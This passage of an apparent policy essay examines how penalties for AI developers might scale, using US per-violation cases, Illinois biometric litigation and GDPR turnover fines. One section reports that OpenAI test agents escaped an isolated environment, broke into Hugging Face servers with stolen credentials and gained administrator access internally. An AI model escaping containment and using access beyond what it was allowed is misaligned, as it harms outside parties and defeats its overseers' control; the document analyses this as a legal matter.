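- The first exposes personal data from a chatbot with 100 million users, at an average cost of $1 to each.
- The second gives ten customers early access to a powerful model without the required safeguards. Each customer brings a one-in-a-thousand chance that an attacker will use the model to do $10 billion of damage, which is an expected harm of $10 million per customer.

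Suppose two developers each cause $100 million in harm, the first with 100 million users and the second with 10. If regulators catch one violation in ten, the formula *h* / *p* (harm divided by the probability of detection) gives the same $1 billion fine for both. A per-user rule would fine the first developer that amount at a rate of $10 per user, but the second would owe only $100, and its expected penalty would be $10. To fine the second developer $1 billion, the rate would have to be $100 million per user, and the first would then owe $10 quadrillion, many times the annual output of the world economy.

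Multiplying a starting amount by a factor for reach does less damage. The earlier hypothetical schedule only triples the penalty for the most widely used products, so reach can make one developer's penalty at most three times the other's. The starting amount can then reflect the danger of the act. But if a regulator bases that amount on total expected harm, adding a factor for reach would count users twice. The factor makes sense when the starting amount reflects only how badly a violation affects each person.

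A legislature could set the penalty at a per-user amount or an amount based on the danger of the act, whichever is larger. A developer with few users could then still face a large penalty for a dangerous act. However, someone would have to estimate the danger, which counting users was meant to avoid.

The number of users also gives little indication of what they use a model for. According to the California report, impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount, and uses in areas such as hiring, health care and criminal justice matter more. A model that ten hospitals use to set drug doses could do more harm than one that ten million people use to write birthday messages.

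### Open weights and internal use

A company can end all use of a model that it hosts by withdrawing it, but it cannot recall published weights. If a developer releases weights in breach of a safety rule, a count of users on the day of release leaves out everyone who obtains a copy later. A penalty based on a count two years later would include them, but it would also charge the developer for use that it could no longer stop and that may have earned it nothing.

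Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model privately for their own use, because they are unlikely to number in the millions. That is reasonable for measuring the spread of bias, but less so for catastrophic misuse, which could take only one such person.

Counting every later user would also discourage releases that break no rule, because a regulator might wrongly find that a careful developer broke one, and the penalty would then grow with each copy. The California report links open models to benefits for innovation, competition, privacy and science, and to a greater risk of misuse. Basing the penalty on what the model could do at release would avoid the problem of later copies, but it would require a good assessment of the model's abilities then.

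A model that a company uses only internally has no outside users, and rules based on user counts may not cover it. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and Latham & Watkins expects that China's rules for AI companions do not cover internal services.

An internal model can be powerful and active, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The number of agents, the hours they ran or the computing power they used would measure internal use better than a count of users. A company could lower the number of agents by giving each one more work, but computing power is harder to disguise because it leaves traces in electricity use and equipment. The detailed logs would still belong to the company, so a regulator would need someone with access to check them, such as the independent auditors that Illinois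 requires.

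## Penalties counted per person or per violation

Many US consumer protection laws make penalties grow with reach without using a formula. They set a small penalty for each violation, and a court then decides how many violations took place. The total depends mostly on whether violations are counted by act, day, person or transaction. At $2,500 per violation, an act that affects one million users brings a penalty of $2,500 if the act counts as one violation, or $2.5 billion if each affected user counts as one.

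Suppose a developer falsely states in its app that a chatbot has passed a safety test. The claim stays up for 30 days, one million people see it, and each sends the chatbot ten messages.

| Unit of violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| The false statement | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each day it stays up | 30 | $75,000 |
| Each person who sees it | 1 million | $2.5 billion |
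| Each message | 10 million | $25 billion |

When a penalty is charged per violation, the amount per violation is the starting point, and the number of violations serves as a measure of reach. Where the law doesn't cap the total, the unit being counted matters far more than the amount. Doubling the amount doubles the penalty, but if a statement reached a million people, counting each person instead of each statement multiplies the penalty by a million. The US Federal Trade Commission seeks penalties per violation from companies that break its orders.

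### The White Castle case

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, in effect since 2008, requires a company to explain in writing what it will do with someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan and obtain a written release before collecting it. People can sue for up to $1,000 for each negligent violation and up to $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The money goes to the people who sue, not the state, but a court has to count violations just as it would for a penalty paid to the state.

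The main case on how to count violations was *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2023. White Castle, a hamburger chain, required employees to scan a fingerprint to open their pay stubs and work computers, and an outside company checked each scan. Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager, alleged that the chain did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the Act took effect.

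White Castle argued that Cothron had sued too late because any violation happened only once, in 2008, with her first scan under the new law. Cothron argued that every scan was a new violation, so she could still sue over the recent ones. A federal appeals court found both readings reasonable and asked the Illinois Supreme Court to choose between them.

The justices sided with Cothron four to three. The majority relied on the ordinary meaning of the Act's words. It reasoned that a company "collects" or "captures" a fingerprint whenever an employee scans one, because the system must take a new image each time to compare with the stored copy. The dissenters argued that employees lose control of their fingerprints only once, because later scans give the company nothing it does not already have.

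White Castle estimated that damages for its 9,500 current and former employees might exceed $17 billion. That is about $1.8 million each, or roughly 360 violations per employee at the $5,000 rate. If each employee had counted as one violation, the maximum would have been $47.5 million, or $9.5 million if the company had only been negligent. White Castle had an incentive to give a high estimate, but the majority did not dispute it. The justices held that they had to apply clear statutory wording even if the result was harsh or unwise.

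The majority also argued that if only the first scan counts, a company that has already broken the law has little reason to stop. This is a fair point, but it does not justify penalizing the thousandth scan as heavily as the first, when later scans do much less harm. A full penalty for the first scan and a small one for each later day of scanning would also give the company a reason to stop.

### How courts and legislators reduce the total

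Under the Act a successful plaintiff "may recover" damages, which the majority of the Illinois justices took to mean that a trial judge can award less than the maximum. The justices saw no sign that legislators wanted to bankrupt companies, and they agreed that a judge could choose an amount that compensates the victims and deters future violations without destroying the business. *Ill. BIPA Rulings Highlight Safety Valve For Defendants* (Stiehl and Dirk, 2023) emphasised this discretion, but the law firm Mintz (2023) pointed out that the court had given trial judges no standard for using it.

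Business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the court to reconsider the count or at least set out principles for the amount. The court refused in July 2023. By then a federal judge had ordered a new trial in a similar case against the railway company BNSF, as Crowell & Moring describes. The judge kept the first jury's finding that BNSF broke the Act recklessly or intentionally, and left the new jury to decide only whether the company should pay damages, and how much.

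The US Constitution limits how large these penalties can be. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court held that an award set by statute violates due process if it is "so severe and oppressive as to be wholly disproportioned to the offense". The railway had overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each. The Court upheld awards of $75 each, more than a hundred times their loss, so the test leaves legislators a lot of room.

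Individually acceptable awards can add up to an unacceptable total. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million illegal automated calls. At the legal minimum of $500 per call, the total came to $925 million. A federal appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider whether a total that large was constitutional. The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines separately limits penalties that the government collects. Judges apply both limits after the fact, based on their sense of proportion, so a company cannot use them to calculate its exposure in advance.

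*$9M White Castle Fingerprint BIPA Deal Clears Final Approval* (Wood, 2024) reports that a federal judge gave final approval to White Castle's $9.39 million settlement on 1 August 2024. Mealey's *Judge Gives Initial Nod To $9.4M White Castle Finger Scan Class Action* (2024) puts the estimated payment at $968 per class member. The company paid about 1/1,800 of the exposure it had warned of, and close to what it would have owed for a single negligent violation per employee.

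The Illinois legislature had responded to the ruling with an amendment, which took effect the next day, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*. Under the amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits one violation, as the law blog Inside Privacy explains, and the person can recover damages at most once. An employee could presumably still bring two claims against a company that scans both their face and their fingerprint.

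The amendment did not specify whether it covered lawsuits already filed. In April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states ruled that it did. The judges reasoned that legislators had changed only the remedy, not the conduct the Act forbids. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois’ Biometric Privacy Law Amendment Deemed Retroactive* (2026) estimated that the ruling could make a difference of millions or even billions of dollars to companies in Illinois. The state's own appeal courts had not yet ruled on the question, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn, and they could disagree.

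Damages in Illinois now depend on how many people's data a company takes, and no longer on how often it takes it. An AI company that took voiceprints from one million Illinois users without their consent could still owe up to $1 billion if it was negligent and $5 billion if it was reckless.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The outcome of the AI cases now in court could depend on the same problem. According to City & State Pennsylvania (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model in an isolated environment in July 2026. The agents found a way onto the internet. Boone reports that they broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026).

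A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the company might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. California sued on 16 November. Its attorney general alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also describes attacks on software code databases, reference websites and foreign government databases that held health information. Other agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

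Part of the suit concerns what OpenAI disclosed. The state points to the gap between the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI admitted and the 27 it had made public. The state also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts they do not know first-hand.

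An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) said that after the attack the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened safeguards in its research systems and created a framework for identifying and disclosing such behaviour. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, which contradicts the state's account of the investigation. The reply does not address how many violations there would be if the state won.

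The attack seems to have fallen outside the reporting rules of SB 53, California's law for frontier developers. According to the public broadcaster KQED, companies must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the rules exclude the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The state instead relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. The state names two defendants, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation oversees.

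The escaped agents were running on experimental models in OpenAI's own tests, so a court cannot measure the attack by counting customers. The table gives the maximum penalty under several possible ways of counting violations, if both defendants were liable for every violation.

| Possible unit | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each day of the attack | 3 | $15,000 |
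| Each loss of control | More than 80 | Just over $400,000 |
| Each agent in the attack | About 700 | About $3.5 million |
| Each Californian user misled about safety | 10 million (assumed) | $50 billion |

Counting agents gives the largest total for the attack, but the number of agents is partly an engineering choice, and one agent working for longer might have done the same damage as ten. Counting losses of control requires deciding what qualifies as one. Rijo notes that the attorney general's press release refers to at least 80 "cyber incidents", while the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. The count also depends on OpenAI's records, so a company that kept poor records or withheld them would face a smaller penalty.

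The last row is based on the state's separate allegation that OpenAI's public assurances about strict controls and constant oversight misled its customers. The state might ask the court to count the people misled. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users worldwide, so 10 million in California is a cautious assumption.

California courts have counted violations for misleading statements in more than one way. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sellers, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person to whom the sellers made false claims. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million, calculated at $1,250 for each marketing communication about pelvic implants. Under the first approach, OpenAI's potential penalty would grow with the number of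 customers it misled, while under the second it would depend on how many statements the company made and how it distributed them.

A company could therefore owe a few thousand dollars for losing control of dangerous agents and billions for describing its controls inaccurately. A court that found this disproportionate could lower the penalty for the inaccurate statements but could not impose more than $2,500 for each violation it found in the tests. For the tests, the other remedies California seeks probably matter more. The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. A court order to rebuild its testing environment could easily cost OpenAI more than $3.5 million.

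### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it encouraged suicide and violence, and that they collected children's data without their parents' consent. Florida law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation can be wilful even if the company didn't realise it was treating people unfairly or deceiving them, as long as it ought to have realised.

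According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13. If each user counted as a violation, the maximum penalty for two million users would be $20 billion. If only children under 13 counted, the maximum for 20,000 of them would be $200 million.

Counting per child fits the data claim well, because OpenAI would have needed consent from a parent of each child. Choosing a unit is harder for the claim that advertisements overstated ChatGPT's reliability. A court could count the advertisements, the people who saw them or the people who subscribed as a result. The complaint seeks only "more than $50,000" under the state's consumer law, in the paragraph on which court should hear the case.

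Eight more attorneys general, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Iowa added a count about the testing of autonomous agents. With Florida's suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims, and each could choose a different unit for counting penalties. OpenAI could owe a penalty in each of the nine states for the same advertisement.

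Florida's maximum of $10,000 per user can be far above the harm. Suppose a fault in a chatbot leads to one death for every million users, and a regulator values a life at $10 million. The expected harm is $10 per user. If regulators catch one violation in ten, the formula *h* / *p* (harm divided by the probability of detection) gives a fine of $100 per user, a hundredth of the maximum. For two million users, the formula gives a total fine of $200 million, while the maximum is $20 billion.

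Counting people works in this example because the harm grows with the number of users. The $10,000 penalty per person makes the maximum so high. That amount suits a fraud that costs each customer thousands of dollars, but most people who use a faulty chatbot lose nothing. A judge can set a lower penalty, but the Florida provision has no formula for how much lower.

### Whether a company can predict the penalty

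A developer deciding whether to break a rule has to guess how a court will count violations. The developer in the earlier examples will comply only if it expects a penalty above $500 million. For the false safety claim seen by one million people, the maximum is $2.5 billion if the court counts people and $75,000 if it counts days. The developer would comply if it expected the court to count people and break the rule if it expected the court to count days.

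The developer's lawyers would also look at what companies actually pay. If they expected the same discount White Castle got, they would expect to pay about $1.4 million on an exposure of $2.5 billion, and the developer would break the rule. White Castle may be an extreme example, because the company's own estimate was so high and because fingerprint scans at work had not obviously hurt anyone. A court might reduce the total much less in a case about deaths.

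Even a small chance of the full amount can deter a developer. If it sees a 25 percent chance that a court will count people and impose the maximum, the average penalty is about $625 million, which is enough to make it comply. This assumes that the company can pay and cares about average costs. Once the possible total exceeds everything the company owns, additional victims do not increase the deterrent.

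A very large maximum penalty also worries companies that follow the rules. If a careful developer under investigation has a 10 percent chance of wrongly losing, a maximum of $2.5 billion means it could face an expected cost of up to $250 million for launching a legal product. It could lower that cost by offering the product to fewer people, but the public would lose out if the product is safe and useful.

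Legislators could remove much of this uncertainty by specifying in the law the unit for counting penalties, as Illinois did 16 years after its Act took effect. They could also set different penalties for violations that put people at risk of death and for those that only mislead them. Violations during internal testing would need another unit, such as each day that a developer runs a dangerous model without the required controls.

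## Fines set as a share of turnover

The European Union mostly avoids the problem of counting violations by tying fines to company size. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The AI Act's cap for model providers follows the same pattern, so eight years of GDPR fines give some idea of how that cap might work.

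AI companies are already subject to the GDPR. *Key GDPR Fines in Mid-2025* (2025) covers a fine on Luka, the maker of the AI companion Replika. In February 2026 Ireland's regulator was investigating the social network X and its Grok AI, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026).

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two caps on fines and no minimum. Failing to secure data or to report a breach can cost a company up to €10 million or 2 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. Using data without a legal basis, denying people their rights over their data or ignoring a regulator's order can cost up to €20 million or 4 percent, again whichever is higher. In both cases, the percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million.

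### The five steps

National authorities impose the fines, and at first the amounts varied widely between them. This led the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the authorities together, to propose a common method in 2022, according to the National Law Review's *Thought top 250 GDPR fines were high*. The final version, the EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023), has five steps.

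In step 1, the authority works out how many fines to impose. If a company breaks several rules in the same or linked uses of data, the total cannot exceed the cap for the most serious violation. Unrelated violations each get their own fine, with no cap on the total. For example, a company that neglects its website's security, fails to inform employees about their data and fails to report a breach would receive three fines.

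Step 2 produces the starting amount. The authority looks up which of the two caps applies and then rates the violation's seriousness:

- for low seriousness, the starting amount is up to 10 percent of the cap;
- for medium seriousness, it is 10 to 20 percent;
- for high seriousness, it is 20 to 100 percent.

To rate a violation's seriousness, the authority considers the number of people affected, the damage to each of them, the sensitivity of the data, the purpose and duration of the violation, and whether the company acted intentionally. It judges the violation as a whole rather than scoring each factor separately. In one of the EDPB's examples, a phone company gave marketers the contact details of all its 4 million customers, in a country of 14 million, against the advice of its data protection officer. Customers suffered only nuisance calls, but the EDPB still rates the violation as highly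 serious.

The authority also considers people whom a violation could have affected. In one example, hospital staff with outdated access rights opened patient files in at least 16 cases but could have opened 20,000, and the authority considers both numbers. A regulator could treat an AI model released without a required safeguard in the same way, even if the model had not yet harmed anyone.

The authority may then reduce the starting amount for smaller companies:

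| Annual turnover | Share of the starting amount that remains |
|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | 0.2–0.4% |
| €2 million to €10 million | 0.3–2% |
| €10 million to €50 million | 1.5–10% |
| €50 million to €100 million | 8–20% |
| €100 million to €250 million | 15–50% |
| €250 million to €500 million | 40–100% |
| Above €500 million | 100% |

In step 3, the authority adjusts the amount for the company's behaviour, including any earlier violations. In one of the EDPB's examples, the fine rises from €100,000 to €130,000 because a credit rating agency profited by charging people to see their own data. In another, it falls from €260,000 to €225,000 because a car rental platform helped its customers replace exposed identity documents. The EDPB gives no standard percentages and warns authorities not to treat the examples as precedents.

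In step 4, the authority checks the fine against the cap. In step 5, it asks whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and can still change it. The EDPB accepts that deterrence depends on how likely a fine is as well as on its size, but no step divides the fine by the probability of detection. An authority could use step 5's "deterrence multiplier" to do this, as long as the fine stayed under the cap.

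### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot company with a turnover of €5 billion trains a model on the private conversations of 5 million Europeans without a legal basis. This is one practice, so it brings one fine, capped at 4 percent of turnover, or €200 million. The authority rates the violation as medium and starts at 15 percent of the cap, or €30 million. The company is too large for a size-based reduction. The authority adds 20 percent of the €30 million because the company profited from the data and subtracts 10 percent of it because the company deleted the conversations promptly. The resulting fine of €33 million is well below the cap, and the authority finds it proportionate.

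In the table, the number of people changes first, then the turnover, while the adjustment for behaviour stays the same. The percentages are plausible choices within the EDPB's ranges, but another authority could choose differently.

| People affected | Turnover | Share of the cap | Fine | Fine per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | €5 billion | 5% (low) | €11 million | €220 |
| 5 million | €5 billion | 15% (medium) | €33 million | €6.60 |
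| 50 million | €5 billion | 30% (high) | €66 million | €1.32 |
| 5 million | €5 million | 15%, then 1% of that for size | €33,000 | Under 1 cent |
| 5 million | €500 million | 15% | €3.3 million | €0.66 |
| 5 million | €50 billion | 15% | €330 million | €66 |

The fine depends far more on turnover than on reach. It rises tenfold when turnover does, but only doubles when a system reaches ten times as many people, and greater reach alone can never raise it above €200 million.

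The resulting fines match harm poorly. If the violation does €1 of harm to each person and regulators catch one violation in ten, the formula *h* / *p* (harm divided by the probability of detection) gives a fine of €10 per person. That would be €500,000 for 50,000 people and €500 million for 50 million people. For the company with €5 billion in turnover, the GDPR method gives €11 million and €66 million, which is too much for the small violation and too little for the large one.

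A company would also struggle to predict its fine. If the authority rated the same violation as highly serious, the starting amount could be anywhere from €40 million to €200 million. Authorities do not have to publish the starting amount or the weight they gave to each factor, so outsiders often cannot check the calculation.

### Why the whole group's turnover counts

When a company belongs to a group, the fine must take account of the whole group's turnover, according to a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) republished by IEU Monitoring. The Court ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen. The ruling stops a large company from lowering its maximum fine by putting its data in a subsidiary with few sales. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said it would defeat such artificial structures.

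The GDPR's turnover-based fines use a concept from competition law, the "undertaking", which treats companies under common control as one economic unit. If a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, the authority can presume control unless the parent proves otherwise. With a smaller stake, the authority must prove that the parent had decisive influence and used it. Suppose an AI laboratory with €1 billion in sales has an investor with €250 billion in sales and a 30 percent stake. The GDPR cap is €40 million if the laboratory stands alone and about €10 billion if the authority proves control.

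A Danish case tested whether a company's fine could be based on the turnover of its whole group. The furniture chain ILVA had kept the data of at least 350,000 former customers for too long. ILVA had sales of about €241 million, and its parent, the Lars Larsen Group, had about €881 million. The prosecutor asked for a fine of 1.5 million Danish kroner (about €201,000), based partly on the group's turnover. The court in Aarhus set the fine at 100,000 kroner (about €13,400) because the prosecutor had charged only ILVA, which ran its own retail business.

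On appeal, a higher Danish court asked the CJEU which turnover to use. The CJEU (2025) replied that the group's turnover determines the maximum fine. To set the actual fine, a court must separately weigh the facts of the violation and the company's real economic capacity, including whether it belongs to a larger group. In September 2025 the Danish court imposed the full 1.5 million kroner, according to the law firm Littler's *The Danish High Court increases GDPR fine to DKK 1.5 million* (2025).

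By the figures in the judgment, basing the 4 percent cap on the group's turnover would have raised it from €20 million to about €35 million. The fine was about 1 percent of the lower cap and 0.6 percent of the higher one, or about 57 cents per customer. The choice of cap therefore made little difference to ILVA, but the group's wealth can still influence a fine far below the cap.

### What regulators have imposed and collected

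Authorities had imposed 2,685 GDPR fines worth about €6.11 billion by 1 March 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026). The two largest, on Meta and TikTok, make up 28 percent of that amount. The table compares four Irish fines with the parent group's sales in the year before each decision. ByteDance, TikTok's parent, is private, so its sales are an estimate from press reports.

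| Company | Decision | Fine | Group sales the year before | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | May 2023 | €1.2 billion | About $117 billion | 1.1% |
| TikTok | April 2025 | €530 million | About $155 billion | 0.4% |
| Google | September 2026 | €403 million | About $400 billion | 0.1% |
| Tinder | November 2026 | €11 million | About $3.5 billion | 0.4% |

Meta's fine was just over a quarter of the 4 percent cap, and Google's was about 3 percent of it.

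The decisions also take years. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google over how it processed location data, after an inquiry that began in 2020. The complaints went back as far as 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026). The inquiry into Tinder over users' requests for their data opened in January 2020 and took almost seven years (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Even ILVA's small fine came seven years after the inspection that found the problem.

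An Irish fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and the regulator cannot collect it while an appeal is pending, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Decisions* page. The amounts paid by January 2026 come from The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026), and the 2025 figures come from an article of the same title by Foxe.

| Year of fine | Imposed | Paid by January 2026 |
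|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | Over €530 million | €125,000 |

By September 2026 the total in fines imposed had reached about €4.5 billion, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, or less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The €125,000 collected for 2025 matches a fine on a Dublin public education body that the Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page lists as collected. TikTok's €530 million fine from the same year is under appeal.

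Most of the unpaid money may still be collected, since courts may uphold the fines, but delay makes a fine cheaper. The developer in the earlier examples would comply if the fine exceeded $500 million. If it expected to pay ten years later and could earn 8 percent a year on the money in the meantime, the fine would have to exceed about $1.08 billion, unless the regulator charged interest. Regulators could reduce this effect by requiring companies to deposit the fine or provide a bank guarantee for it while they appeal.

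### Whether the fines change conduct

There is little good evidence on whether GDPR fines make companies behave better. *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (Lancieri, 2022) reviewed 26 studies of the GDPR and California's privacy law, and none found a meaningful improvement in people's privacy. Those studies measured the effect of the laws as a whole, though, and predate most of the large fines.

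Fines may also cost companies more than the sum they pay. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues) found that share prices fell by about 1 percent on average in the three days after a fine, and that the loss in market value was usually far larger than the fine. For a company worth €1 trillion, a 1 percent fall is €10 billion. But investors may be reacting to the prospect that the company will have to change a profitable product rather than to the fine itself, and a three-day fall may not last. The study also does not show that the fall leads managers to change what they do.

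The effect of a fine is hard to separate from the effect of the investigation. Google had made several changes to how it processes user data before it was fined, according to The Irish Times. Fear of a fine may have prompted them, but so may the regulator's questions, bad publicity or other countries' laws. *Are data protection fines effective?*, from the trade publication Privacy Laws & Business, suggests that large companies may worry more about their reputation and share price than about fines. It cites Vodafone as a company that cooperated, improved its processes and paid.

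A convincing study would compare similar companies under strict and lenient authorities, before and after a large fine. Even then, researchers would see only the violations that someone had discovered.

### The objection that turnover is the wrong base

Economists have criticised revenue-based fines in competition law, which used them long before the GDPR. Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013) argue in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* that such fines can push prices up and bear little relation to what the offender gained.

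The effect on prices works as follows. A company sells *q* units at price *P*, and each unit costs *c* to supply. With probability *p* it will pay a fine equal to a share *t* of its revenue. Its expected profit is

(*P* − *c*)*q* − *ptPq* = (1 − *pt*) × (*P* − *c* / (1 − *pt*)) × *q*.

The company therefore sets its price as if each unit cost *c* / (1 − *pt*) instead of *c*. This raises the price, so customers already harmed by the violation also pay more.

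Fines set as a share of turnover can lead companies to raise prices. The increase is tiny at GDPR and AI Act rates but large enough to matter for heavy competition fines. Suppose a chatbot subscription costs €10 a month to supply and its most profitable price is €20, with demand that falls steadily to zero at €30. If the company has a one-in-ten chance of being fined 4 percent of revenue, the most profitable price rises by 2 cents. For a cartel with the same costs and demand and an even chance of being fined 30 percent of revenue, it rises by 88 cents.

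The weak link between turnover and what a company gains from an offence is a bigger problem. A 2 percent fine on €1 billion in sales is €20 million, which is 40 percent of the year's profit for a retailer with a 5 percent profit margin but only 5 percent for a software company with a 40 percent margin. The software company may also have gained much more from misusing data. Because unrelated sales also raise the cap, a specialised company reaches its cap sooner than a conglomerate that committed the same offence.

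In 2020 a German court cut the telecoms company 1&1's fine from €9.55 million to €900,000. It criticised the German authorities' method for relying too heavily on worldwide turnover, according to Orrick's *EDPB Releases New Guidelines on the Calculation of Administrative Fines* (2022). The EDPB's method gives more weight to the seriousness of the infringement, but turnover still determines the general size of fines for large companies.

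The main argument for basing fines on turnover is that it appears in a company's accounts, while gain and harm require estimates that the company will dispute. As Polinsky and Shavell showed, a fine based on a slight underestimate of the gain can fail to deter at all. Turnover also rises roughly with a company's ability to pay, so a regulator can set fines large enough to matter to a very large company without ruining a small one. Within the GDPR's ranges, an authority can still take harm and gain into account.

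Turnover is a weaker guide to an AI developer's ability to pay, because many developers spend more than they earn. A developer with €20 billion in sales and €30 billion in costs would pay a fine from its investors' money.

The European Commission starts its cartel fines from sales of the affected product and uses total turnover only for the cap. Applying this method to AI developers would stop Google's advertising sales from inflating a fine over an AI model. But many people use chatbots for free, and a free product has no sales from which to calculate a fine.

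### Large risks and little revenue

Turnover-based fines work worst for a developer that could do great damage before it sells much. Suppose a laboratory has raised €3 billion from investors, sells nothing yet and saves €50 million by skipping safety work. Under the AI Act, its maximum fine is €15 million. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected penalty is at most €1.5 million, far less than the laboratory saved.

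The GDPR's cap of €20 million is not much higher, and the EDPB's reductions for small companies widen the gap. For a company with turnover below €2 million, the starting amount for even the most serious violation would be at most €80,000. In the EDPB's example, a dating app with €500,000 in sales sells its users' sensitive data to brokers. The starting amount is between €10,000 and €50,000, against a cap of €20 million. An authority does not have to apply the reduction, and probably should not for a well-funded laboratory.

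Under the GDPR, the cap on a fine depends on turnover in the year before the authority's decision, not the year of the violation. If a laboratory commits a violation while its sales are small, and the authority decides the case six years later, after a year with €10 billion in sales, a 4% cap would be €400 million. This makes the fine a stronger deterrent for a laboratory that expects to grow quickly, but not for one that expects to fail or to stay in research for years.

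Legislators could base the fine on spending instead. If the laboratory spends €2 billion a year on AI development, a 4 percent cap would allow a fine of €80 million, and the expected penalty would be €8 million. The cap would have to be 25 percent of spending to make the €50 million saving unprofitable. Spending is harder to measure than sales, since a company can shift costs to a partner that supplies its computing power, but investors and auditors already require records of it.

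A laboratory that claims it cannot pay such a fine must meet the EDPB's strict standard for a reduction. It must supply accounts for the past five years and projections for the current year and the next two, and prove that the fine would destroy its viability and most of the value of its assets. It must also show that no buyer is likely to take over the business. A laboratory with a powerful model and sought-after researchers would struggle to prove this last point, because a larger rival would probably buy it.

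## Higher penalties for repeat offenders

New York's maximum penalty triples after a developer's first violation, and most penal codes also punish repeat offenders more harshly. Economists have struggled to justify this. Emons (2001), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, called rising penalties "still a puzzle". Miceli (2023), in *Expressive Law and Escalating Penalties*, reported that they still challenge scholars seeking an economic explanation.

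A fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection (*h* / *p*) already makes a developer bear the harm it can expect to cause. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the fine for skipping a $50 million test that would prevent $30 million of harm is $300 million. The expected fine is $30 million, less than the cost of the test, so the developer skips it. If the cost and the harm are the same the next year, the formula gives the same fine. Doubling the fine for the repeat offense would raise the expected fine to $60 million, and the developer would spend $50 million to prevent $30 million of harm.

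A regulator that wants to stop a violation altogether also does not need a higher penalty for repeat offenders, because making the first violation unprofitable is enough to prevent later ones.

An uplift for repeat offenders can therefore help only where the ordinary fine is too low. That is common, because detection costs money and legislatures cap fines. But a legislature that thinks a fine is too low could raise it for everyone, so supporters of an uplift have to explain why first-time offenders should pay less.

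### The value of a clean record

One argument for higher penalties for repeat offenders is that they also help deter first offences. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence*, point out that a person considering a first offence knows that getting caught will also raise the penalty for any later one.

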